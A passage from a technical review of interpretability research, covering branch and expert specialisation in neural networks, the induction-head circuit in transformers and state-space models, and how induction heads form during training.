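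Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, examined the part played by gradient descent, the usual training procedure. They studied networks that add up the outputs of M branches with identical designs and different starting values:

f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x)

If L is the error and θ_k are the weights of branch k, the gradient for that branch is

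∂L/∂θ_k = (∂v_k/∂θ_k)ᵀ · (∂L/∂f)

The last factor is the same for every branch. It measures how the error changes with the combined output, so it shrinks towards zero once the network as a whole gets an example right. The other factor measures how branch k's weights affect that branch's own output. When one branch learns to handle an example, the shared factor shrinks, so the other branches' weights get smaller updates from that example.

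Brokman and Gilboa examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error, to see whether trained branches still interfere with each other. An entry for weights in two different branches describes how changing one weight would affect the other's gradient. Every such entry contains the branch's own factor, so it is zero if that factor is zero. The matrix then has non-zero blocks only along its diagonal, one for each branch, and each branch can settle without affecting the others.

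In the researchers' CIFAR-10 classifier, which summed 16 small ResNets, the first-layer part of the table had nearly this form. Some branches specialised: one was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about whole bodies. Other branches were silent, contributing almost nothing on any image. When the researchers added branches to a tiny network of single neurons, the number of active branches stayed nearly constant, so most of the added ones were silent.

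They also trained an image generator with nine branches. The branches separated highlights, diffuse light, colour and texture in generated faces, and fur, whiskers and eyes in generated animals. They had not specified this division in advance.

The mathematical argument depends on assumptions that ordinary training may not satisfy. It treats training as finished when the gradient for each example is close to zero, but training usually ends with gradients that only cancel on average. Brokman and Gilboa conjecture the key step, that each branch's own factor vanishes for most weights.

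The split of the gradient also explains less than the feedback loop does. It holds even when each branch is a single neuron, so it can explain why units come to do different work, but not why colour detectors form alongside other colour detectors. That grouping requires a branch with early and later parts that shape each other. Brokman and Gilboa also didn't test whether the same specialisations reappear with a new seed, so their results concern how specialisation arises, not whether it is universal.

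### A division that exists without branches

The feedback loop explains why branches become different, but not why AlexNet's branches divide the same way each time. Voss and colleagues suspected that this division already exists in ordinary networks and that branches only expose it. Unbranched networks contain the same Gabor filters and colour detectors. If the colour detectors connect mainly to colour features in the next layer, and the Gabor filters mainly to edge features, the two groups are already nearly separate, and training a branched network only has to place one group in each branch.

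To test this, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where there are no branches. They replaced each weight with its absolute value, because inhibition is as much a connection as excitation, and applied singular value decomposition. This method writes a table as a sum of simple patterns, starting with the largest:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u contains a score for every neuron in the first layer, each v contains one for every neuron in the second, and σ is the size of the pattern. Neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer.

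Suppose each layer has two colour neurons and two edge neurons, with weights of size 3 between neurons of the same kind and 1 between neurons of different kinds. Subtracting the average, 2, leaves +1 for each pair of the same kind and −1 for each mixed pair. A single pattern reproduces this whole table. Each colour neuron has a score of +1 and each edge neuron a score of −1, and each entry is the product of the two neurons' scores. The decomposition finds the two groups without using any information about what the neurons detect.

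In InceptionV1, the largest pattern separated colour from black-and-white, and the second largest seemed to follow spatial frequency. Colour was also the largest pattern in a version trained on Places365. This led to the prediction that a layer with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well as colour. Voss and colleagues built a small ImageNet model with its first layer split into four branches. One held high-frequency black-and-white filters, another held mid-frequency filters that were mostly black-and-white, a third held mid-frequency colour filters, and the fourth held low-frequency colour filters.

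That success is stronger evidence than another sighting of the original split, because the hypothesis could have failed. But it rests on one model, and a person judged what each branch contained. The decomposition is also open to doubt unless the average was subtracted first, as in the example above. Without that step, the largest pattern in a table with no negative numbers always has scores of a single sign and mainly reflects how strongly each neuron connects overall, so it might show only that colour neurons have weaker or stronger weights in general. Voss and colleagues don't describe subtracting the average, although their note on who did what calls the method "weight PCA", which normally includes it.

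A direct test would be to train branched and unbranched networks, match their features, and check whether the feature groups in the unbranched networks predict the branches in the branched ones. A comparison with shuffled weights would also help.

### Later layers of InceptionV1

Voss and colleagues could count features only in layers where they had classified most of the neurons. For mixed4a, they could say only that the five-by-five branch seemed to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. Many neurons in the later layers are polysemantic, so Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied features instead of individual neurons. Bozoukov trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder covered all the branches in its layer together and allowed 32 active features at a time.

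The results agree with the earlier impression of mixed4a. In mixed4b, the five-by-five branch holds many features for animals in a particular pose or position in the picture, such as animals facing left. In mixed4c, this branch mixes pose features with general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e its features are often specific to a species. Most colour features in mixed4d are in the one-by-one branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit from features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, through a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, to features for dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. Neurons in the five-by-five branches contributed most to these features.

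"Most" is a weaker claim here than in the earlier layers. The five-by-five branch typically accounts for between 40% and 60% of an animal feature, measured by the size of the feature's direction across the layer's neurons. The branch contains about an eighth of the neurons in these layers, but whether its share of the feature is high depends on how size is measured. A random direction would have about an eighth of its squared length in the branch, but about 35% of its length (√(1/8) ≈ 0.35). Bozoukov doesn't specify which measure the plots use or compare the features with random directions. The paper gives examples from one network and doesn't fully classify the features.

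If the pattern is real, it also reopens the question of how much filter size affects specialisation. Voss and colleagues argued that filter size can't be the whole explanation because the five-by-five branches of two neighbouring layers specialise in different things. Bozoukov finds that branches with the same filter size attract similar features in several neighbouring layers, as one would expect if filter size mattered.

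### Residual blocks as branches

Networks with explicit branches have become less common, but many modern networks have residual blocks, which add their output to a running sum. Voss and colleagues point out that such blocks can act as branches. Two blocks in a row compute

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If the second block doesn't use what the first one added, the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x), and the blocks work in parallel. The second block still receives the first one's output, so it is a branch only to the extent that its weights leave that output unused.

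Voss and colleagues say they usually see residual blocks specialise in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, perhaps because a block's exact position matters less there, but they give no counts. Transformers use the same kind of running sum, but the closer counterpart of a branch in a language model is an expert.

### Experts in language models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer. A small component called the router decides which of them process each token. It multiplies the token's hidden state h, taken from the residual stream, by a table of weights P:

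g = Ph

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router gives every expert a score for each token. The experts with the k highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. Experts in the same layer don't take input from one another, so they fit the definition of branches. Unlike AlexNet's branches, each expert processes only some of the inputs, and most models are also trained to spread tokens evenly across experts.

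Early evidence for specialisation by subject was weak. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports no obvious link between topic and choice of expert. Routing seemed to depend more on the form of the text. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation. Later studies found finer divisions. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to describe what each of a layer's 128 experts handles. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled descriptions concern Java programming, while another expert handles web pages and a third handles geometry. Each expert's theme accounts for 1.9% to 6.7% of the descriptions sampled from the other experts.

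The degree of specialisation differs considerably between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) finds that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model favour either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, rates Qwen models as specialists and DeepSeek and GLM models as generalists. Models are more alike at a coarser level. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that four separately developed models all rely on experts shared between languages in their middle layers.

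Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain these divisions by the geometry of the hidden states. Because the router only multiplies by a fixed table, two tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

They prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. On this account, experts divide up structure already present in the hidden states, much as Voss and colleagues proposed for branches. This structure needn't match human categories. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, and the experts diverged only as the model generated its answer.

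### Do the same experts return with a new seed?

Experts, like neurons, have no fixed order, so researchers must match them between models before comparing them. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) pairs experts using a summary of their weights that doesn't depend on neuron order, then aligns the neurons within each pair. After alignment, the error stayed low along a straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned models. This suggests that paired experts do compatible work, but it doesn't identify what any pair specialises in.

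The clearest positive result comes from *PRISM* (2026), which describes a mixture of experts that learns from several existing vision models (its teachers). When the experts were matched across seeds, the same broad pattern appeared, in which different teachers used different groups of experts. The division was sharp in the early and middle layers and blurred in the deepest. However, the separate teachers supplied ready-made categories for this division, which a language model trained only to predict text does not have.

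Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, measured how easily the assignment of tokens to experts changes in language models. The main model was small, with 16 experts per layer, four of them active for each token. Xin trained copies from the same starting weights, so that expert numbers stayed comparable, and changed one thing at a time. Reordering the training data changed 96% of routing decisions by the end of training. Changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent changed 93%. Prediction quality stayed within the range normally seen between random seeds.

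Near-ties cause the divergence, because a rounding difference can swap two experts with almost equal scores. The newly chosen expert then learns from that token, the weights change, and further decisions flip. Early in training, the flipped decisions were almost exactly the ones with near-equal scores. An ordinary model with the same number of active parameters, trained at the same precision, was far more stable. After a similar tiny change, its predictions moved about 13% as far as they would have with a new seed, compared with 81% for the mixture of experts.

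The figures of 93% and 96% make the assignments look more random than they are. Xin counted a decision as changed if even one of the four chosen experts differed. There are 1,820 ways to choose four experts from 16, so two routers choosing at random would agree on about one decision in 1,820. The models trained on different data orders agreed on 4%, about 70 times as often. With 64 experts and 16 active, nearly every decision changed, but this measure counts a swap of one expert the same as a completely different choice.

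Timing also mattered. When Xin made a small numerical change a tenth of the way through training, about 60% of decisions differed at the end, compared with 15% when the change came at 84%. The division of labour seems to settle gradually, which fits a feedback loop, although the models were tiny and were trained on only 20 million tokens.

A token can also change experts while the experts' specialisms stay the same. If two experts both handle Java, it may not matter which one receives a given line of code. To test for recurring specialists, researchers would have to train several language models from different seeds, match their experts, and check whether each model had one for Java, one for geometry and so on. Xin didn't do this across seeds. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compares three seeds and finds similar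 prediction quality and similar numbers of unused experts, but these measures could match even if the experts' roles differed completely between seeds.

There is some reason to expect the division of work to vary between training runs, because a model may work well with many different divisions. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers with four experts to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Models whose routers stayed at their random starting values reached 100% accuracy, just like models with trained routers. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) similarly concludes that the layout of the routing doesn't determine language-modelling quality.

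### Brain regions

Brains also have specialised regions, and these are similar enough from person to person that neuroscientists can name them and say what they do. Voss and colleagues give the visual and auditory cortex and two language areas as examples. Their closest comparison is with V2, an area of the primate visual cortex that contains different kinds of stripe. One kind responds to orientation or brightness, while another contains neurons selective for colour. This resembles AlexNet's split between black-and-white edges and colour. Voss and colleagues say they lack expertise in neuroscience and are unsure how useful the analogy is.

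In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes were struck that specialisation arose without rules specific to each branch. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanisms. If artificial networks are a guide, the important step may be whatever first separates the brain's pathways. Their example is the two main visual streams, one of which identifies objects while the other represents where they are.

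The comparison with the brain is weaker when it comes to where each function ends up. Identical branches, such as AlexNet's, can specialise reliably and still swap roles from one seed to the next. In humans, the visual and auditory cortex seldom swap roles. This could be because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* suggests another explanation, based on its ten networks with unlike branches. Regions that take on the same task in every individual may have a structure suited to it. If so, the brain would need some of the area-specific development that Nolan and Hawes thought might be unnecessary.

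Nolan and Hawes also propose a test of the analogy. Researchers could build networks whose branches resemble known brain pathways, disturb one branch, and compare the effect with that of using light or drugs to alter the activity of the corresponding neurons in an animal.

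## How an induction head works and which models have one

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head attends to what followed "Mrs" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". It relies on a head in an earlier layer to do this. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this circuit in small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs.

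### Where a head reads and what it copies

Let x(i) be the residual stream at position i. An attention head multiplies it by three tables of weights to get a query W_Q x(i), a key W_K x(i) and a value W_V x(i). The query at position i and the key at position j together give a score:

s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A function called softmax turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

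A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m))

The sum runs over positions m up to and including i, because the model has to predict the next token and can't read ahead. The head then adds a weighted sum to the stream at position i:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV x(j), where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_O is a fourth table, which turns values back into the format of the stream. The formulas leave out some scaling steps.

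The four tables only act in pairs, W_QK (the QK circuit) and W_OV (the OV circuit). At the end of the network, another table, W_U, turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. If researchers record the attention shares in one run and hold them fixed in the next, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the input tokens. This let Elhage and colleagues study what a head copies separately from where it reads.

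### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the first layer, the stream at position j contains only the token's embedding e(j), a list of numbers representing the token, and perhaps some information about its position. The score between the current token at position i and an earlier one at position j is e(i)ᵀ W_QK e(j), plus any effect of position. This score does not depend on the token before position j. The key for "fox" is the same in "red fox" as in "blue fox", so a head at a later "red" cannot select the "fox" that followed "red".

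One-layer models copy more crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in these models as collections of "skip-trigrams", rules about an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in the training data, and makes the model more likely to predict them. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied. Some of this copying resembles induction. For example, a tokeniser may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph", but only because the model has learned how these particular tokens relate.

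Skip-trigrams also cause characteristic errors. If a head makes "mind" likely after "keep … in" and "bay" likely after "keep … at", it must also favour "keep … in bay". The current token affects only how much the head attends to "keep", and attending to "keep" always promotes the same words.

Olsson and colleagues tested what one-layer models were missing in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key before it:

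new k(j) = σ(α) k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) k(j − 1)

Training sets the number α for each head, and the function σ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. Ordinary one-layer models gained little from a longer context, but one-layer models with mixed keys gained substantially. This fits the explanation that an induction head needs keys with information about two neighbouring tokens.

### The circuit on a repeated sequence

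In an ordinary transformer, a previous-token head provides this information. It attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity into the stream. Suppose the text so far is "red fox ran red", with one token per word:

| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Matches the query "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | fox | red came before | yes |
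| 3 | ran | fox came before | no |
| 4 | red | ran came before | no |

At position 4, the induction head's query represents the current token, "red". Its keys represent the records in the third column, so the query matches position 2 rather than the earlier "red" at position 1. If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 98%, of the attention. The OV circuit then copies "fox" from position 2 and raises its logit.

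If the next token is "fox", the query at position 5 matches the record at position 3, and the head promotes "ran". The head can repeat a whole passage this way, one token at a time. When no record matches, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and added almost nothing.

An induction head's rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

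*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) gives a construction for the whole circuit, including the previous-token head. In the first layer, the query at position i matches the position embedding (the numbers that mark a place in the text) for i − 1, so the head attends to the previous token. It stores that token in one half of the stream and leaves the current token in the other. The second layer compares the current token with the stored previous tokens and returns the token paired with the match. Trained heads are less exact; for example, the previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues found also attended somewhat to the current token and the token two places back.

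### Composition through keys

Let P be the OV circuit of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at position j is roughly e(j) + P e(j − 1). If the query uses only the current token, the induction head's score becomes

s(i, j) ≈ e(i)ᵀ W_QK e(j) + e(i)ᵀ W_QK P e(j − 1)

The first term compares the current token with the token at position j, as a one-layer model does. The second compares it with the token before position j, and in an induction head this term is large when the two tokens match. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. Earlier heads can also contribute to queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition).

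They measured the strength of K-composition between two heads as

‖W_QK P‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖P‖)

which is the same kind of measure as the one in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. In the two-layer model they studied most closely, they first reported significant K-composition between a single previous-token head and several second-layer heads, and no other significant composition. A software bug had distorted the figures. The corrected version keeps the main connection but adds others, including input to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in this tiny model, then, the two-head circuit is a simplification.

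A large value shows that two heads are connected, but not that the connection matches identical tokens, so Elhage and colleagues tested for matching using eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a table M if Mv = λv for some combination of tokens v, meaning that M only scales v. For copying, M is W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E holds the token embeddings, and a positive eigenvalue means that a combination of tokens raises its own logits. For matching, M is W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E. Both tables had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in the induction heads, whereas random tables have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones on average.

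The test is informative even though the researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, because strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues. A more serious problem is that positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that a head copies every token. For example, the table with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues treat the test as strong evidence rather than proof.

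In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restates the circuit in terms of features. The previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), meaning that X was present one token earlier. The induction head matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one. Its OV circuit then turns the feature Y at that earlier position into say(Y), which promotes Y as the output. In this description, X can be broader than a single token.

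### Scoring heads on random tokens

Analysing weights in this way is much harder in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

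The prefix-matching score is the average attention to the correct place:

prefix score = (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, j + 1)

Here j is the position of an earlier copy of the token at position i, and N is the number of tokens that have an earlier copy. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*. They choose 50 different tokens at random, leaving out the most frequent 4% and the least frequent 4%, and repeat the sequence four times. They average the attention over the 150 tokens in the last three copies, then over 25 such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score below 0.02, and one that always attended only to the correct position would score 1.

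The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. When the head attends to position j, the vector W_U W_OV x(j) gives its direct effect on every logit. Copying requires the entry for the token at position j to be high relative to the other entries, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Random tokens matter because, in ordinary text, a head could score well by attending to any earlier word that could plausibly come next. Even so, a high score doesn't prove that a head belongs to the two-head circuit. Many studies, including one by Pouw and colleagues, compute only the prefix-matching score, which shows where a head attends but not what it copies. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reports that the scores form a continuum, though some heads stand out clearly. The number of heads counted as induction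 heads therefore depends partly on the cut-off.

The scores also don't show how the head finds the right position. Elhage and colleagues point out that a different algorithm is possible in transformers whose residual stream contains position embeddings. An earlier head can find the previous copy of the current token and pass on its position. The later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This algorithm uses Q-composition instead of K-composition and needs no previous-token head, but it could produce the same scores. Two models with equally strong induction heads may therefore have different circuits.

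Finally, a head can score well even if the model doesn't depend on it in ordinary text. Testing for that dependence requires ablation, which means removing the head's output and measuring the effect.

### Transformers that have induction heads

The strongest evidence for the circuit itself comes from small attention-only models, because researchers have traced it through their weights. Elhage and colleagues also report that large models form many induction heads, whose basic building block is K-composition with a previous-token head.

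Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers of different sizes and designs, some trained on different data. Induction heads formed early in training, and rather suddenly, in models with more than one layer, but never in ordinary one-layer models. This evidence is much broader than that for curve detectors, which have been found in a handful of image classifiers, and it includes a case where the theory predicts no induction heads. For the larger models, however, the evidence comes mainly from the models' behaviour.

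Models from other organisations have induction heads too. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy random tokens in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Their training text ranged from 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia to more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) reports reproducing the earlier findings on induction heads in the Pythia series. These models differ in their data and details, but all are transformers trained to predict the next token, so the results are little evidence about other designs.

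Pouw and colleagues looked for induction heads in SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech. It represents speech as tokens that each cover 25 milliseconds of sound. They adapted the prefix-matching score to real prompts, which paired written sentences with their spoken versions, and the model had to produce speech for a new written sentence. They ranked the heads separately for speech and text tokens and selected the top 50 for each. The two groups shared 25 heads, and the other 25 in each were specific to speech or to text. SpiritLM has about a thousand heads, so two random selections of 50 would share only two or three. Ablating the speech-specific heads harmed the model's ability to follow the examples about as much as ablating all 50 top speech heads, while ablating random heads had little effect.

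The same heads can therefore continue patterns in both text and speech. This is weaker evidence that induction heads arise independently in speech models, because SpiritLM began as Llama-2-7B, a text model that already had them. Llama 2 scored higher than SpiritLM on random text tokens, so training on speech may have weakened induction. Training a model on speech alone, from random starting weights, would be a better test of whether the heads arise independently.

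### The same lookup without attention

State-space models offer a harder test of universality because they have no attention heads. A transformer keeps the streams of all earlier positions and compares the current query with each of them. Mamba, a widely studied state-space model, instead compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size. Each layer first mixes the current token with the three before it, using a short convolution, and then updates the state:

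c(i) = SiLU(Conv(x(i), x(i − 1), x(i − 2), x(i − 3)))
h(i) = Fₐ(c(i)) ∘ h(i − 1) + F_b(c(i))

SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Fₐ determines how much of the old state h(i − 1) remains, and F_b determines what the layer adds.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced induction in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They used sequences in which token B follows token A and A later appears again, so the model should predict B next. They replaced individual parts of the computation with values from an altered sequence and measured how far the logit of B fell. It fell most when they replaced the state in layer 17 of 24. Information about the pair entered that state one position after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. When A appeared again, the model used this state to retrieve B.

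The convolution plays the role of the previous-token head, and the state plays that of the induction head. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, apart from the delay of one position, which they call "off by one". They could not explain the delay, which seems unnecessary because the convolution at B's own position already covers both tokens. They compared the two circuits by inspection and did not measure how closely the circuits match.

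To compare the models' features, they trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data, and found the best match in Mamba for each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, close to the 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds. Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81, so part of the mismatch comes from the method. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to particular tokens, and models can share many of these without combining them in the same way.

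Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared how different model designs solve the same task. They trained small models from scratch on lists of keys and values followed by one of the keys, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", where the answer is 3. Then they replaced the relevant key in the list, which made the answer unrecoverable, and restored the original activity at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring the activity at the "3" brings the answer back, the first layer must have stored the key there, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the final position brings the answer back, the first layer has already done the whole lookup.

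The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models. The Based model alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation than standard attention. DeltaNet, like Mamba, keeps a running state.

| Design | Original list | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
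| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Mamba and DeltaNet get most answers right, but they do the lookup within a single layer, which accuracy alone would not reveal. This may partly explain why they perform worse than the transformer, since Arora and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the one-layer approach can store less than two-layer induction.

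Arora and colleagues count Mamba's method as induction because it still links a key with its value first and then looks the pair up. In nine of the ten versions that learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution in Mamba's first layer moved information about the key to the next key, the position just after the value. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, or shortened it to cover only the current token, Mamba could not learn the task.

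A second task used sentences generated from an artificial grammar, in which the distance between keys and their values varied. Without convolutions, Mamba still reached 93.4%, and restoring the value's position now brought back most of the lost performance. It had learned two-layer induction, much like a transformer. Mamba can therefore learn either method, depending on the task and the other components available.

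Transformers and Mamba both link neighbouring tokens and then look up the match, but they use different components, often store the link at different positions, and may need a different number of layers. Knowing the circuit in a transformer would help a researcher decide what to look for in Mamba, but the researcher would still have to locate it.

### Longer matches, similar words and whole concepts

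In one variant of the circuit, one earlier head records the previous token and another records the token two places back, so the induction head can match two tokens instead of one. This helps when a common word such as "the" has appeared many times with different continuations. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of such circuits in other two-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in larger models can also match similar tokens, not just identical ones, and promote a counterpart of the token they find. A head could then translate a sentence word by word, by finding the current word's counterpart in the other language, attending to the word after it, and promoting that word's translation. The circuit would need only QK and OV tables that treat words with similar meanings alike. The researchers saw individual heads behave this way but had not traced the mechanism through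 the weights.

Words of several tokens pose a problem for this account. A French phrase for "potatoes" may take four tokens where the English word takes two, so copying token by token won't translate it. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words or names. They showed a model some random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the same random tokens followed by "w". In a corrupted version, they replaced everything before the repetition, so that there was no "waxwing" to copy. They then took one head's output from just before the final "w" in the intact prompt, inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one, and measured the effect on "ax":

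concept score = average of [P(second token, head restored) − P(second token, corrupted)]

The next token at that position is "w". A head that copied only the next token would promote "w", so an increase for "ax" suggests that the head carries the whole word. For comparison, they also scored each head on how much it promoted the next token when the tokens to be copied were random.

Few heads ranked near the top of both lists. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word, such as "ane" in "window-p-ane". Some heads promoted the second of several random tokens, but their largest effects were at most a third as strong. This makes it less likely that concept heads simply copy several tokens at once.

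Ablating concept heads and token heads also had different effects. Without the top concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the top token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy ordinary English words in either case. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from a model and asked it to copy a passage, it often paraphrased instead. Llama-3-8b, for example, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression.

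These results complicate the proposal that the heads that copy literal text also translate. In the larger models that Feucht and colleagues studied, one set of heads seems to do most of the literal copying and another most of the translation, though the separation was weaker for single-token words and less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Some heads do both. For example, the third-ranked token head in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words.

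The prefix-matching score measures only attention to the next token, so a survey that relies on it will tend to miss concept heads. Both kinds of head appear in several models, which shows that the division of labour recurs. However, Feucht and colleagues identified the heads by their effects and attention and did not trace how earlier layers form their keys, so the findings don't show that the models build this division in the same way.

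## When induction heads form during training

Induction heads usually form early in training, over a short period. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change because several measurements of the model shift at about the same time. If separately trained models all go through this change, they are alike in how they develop as well as in the circuits they end up with.

### Three changes at once

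To measure how much a model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues compared its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so lower is better. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. After the phase change the gap was about 0.4, so the model assigned the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. The gap then stayed about the same for the rest of training, and hardly differed between models of 13 million and 13 billion parameters.

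The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same period. The loss curve also had a small bump, where loss briefly fell faster instead of continuing to slow as it normally does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* dates them to between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and between 1 and 3 billion for its small models. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

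Olsson and colleagues trained each of the 34 models, which had between one and 40 layers, only once, so they could not compare seeds. For the larger models they had about 15 snapshots, most of them taken after twice as many steps as the one before, so they could tell only roughly whether events happened at the same time. Models trained on the same data set also saw the same texts in the same order. This could partly explain why they changed at similar points in training, although small models trained only on books went through the change too. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens. That may have affected when the small models changed, but it can't explain the change itself, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and did not go through it.

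### Changing the architecture to move the date

Olsson and colleagues used their models with mixed keys ("smeared key" models) to test whether induction heads were responsible for the timing of the phase change. If ordinary models are delayed by missing information about the previous token, one-layer models with mixed keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones should go through it sooner than ordinary models of the same depth.

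Both predictions held. The one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than an ordinary two-layer model trained the same way. Olsson and colleagues present smeared-key models only at these two sizes, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models. Even with the previous token supplied, the models did not form induction heads at once, and this delay remains to be explained.

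### What the network has to learn first

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of the delay by controlling parts of a network while it trained. The network had two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them didn't help.

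The network soon learned to output one of the two labels in the input, but for a long time it picked between them at random, with 50% accuracy. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

The researchers repeated the training with some of the internal activity "clamped", meaning fixed from the start at the values a finished circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest. They concluded that three subcircuits have to develop together: the previous-token head in the first layer, and the matching and the copying of labels in the second.

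With a single induction head and nothing clamped, the phase change took about 200,000 training steps. Supplying perfect attention to the previous item barely changed its shape, but supplying everything the first layer does shortened the phase change to about 75,000 steps. The loss fell smoothly from the start when only the copying of labels was left to learn, and almost as smoothly when only the matching was left.

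A small example shows how parts that learn smoothly alone can produce a jump together. Suppose that a, b and c measure how well each part works, and that the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

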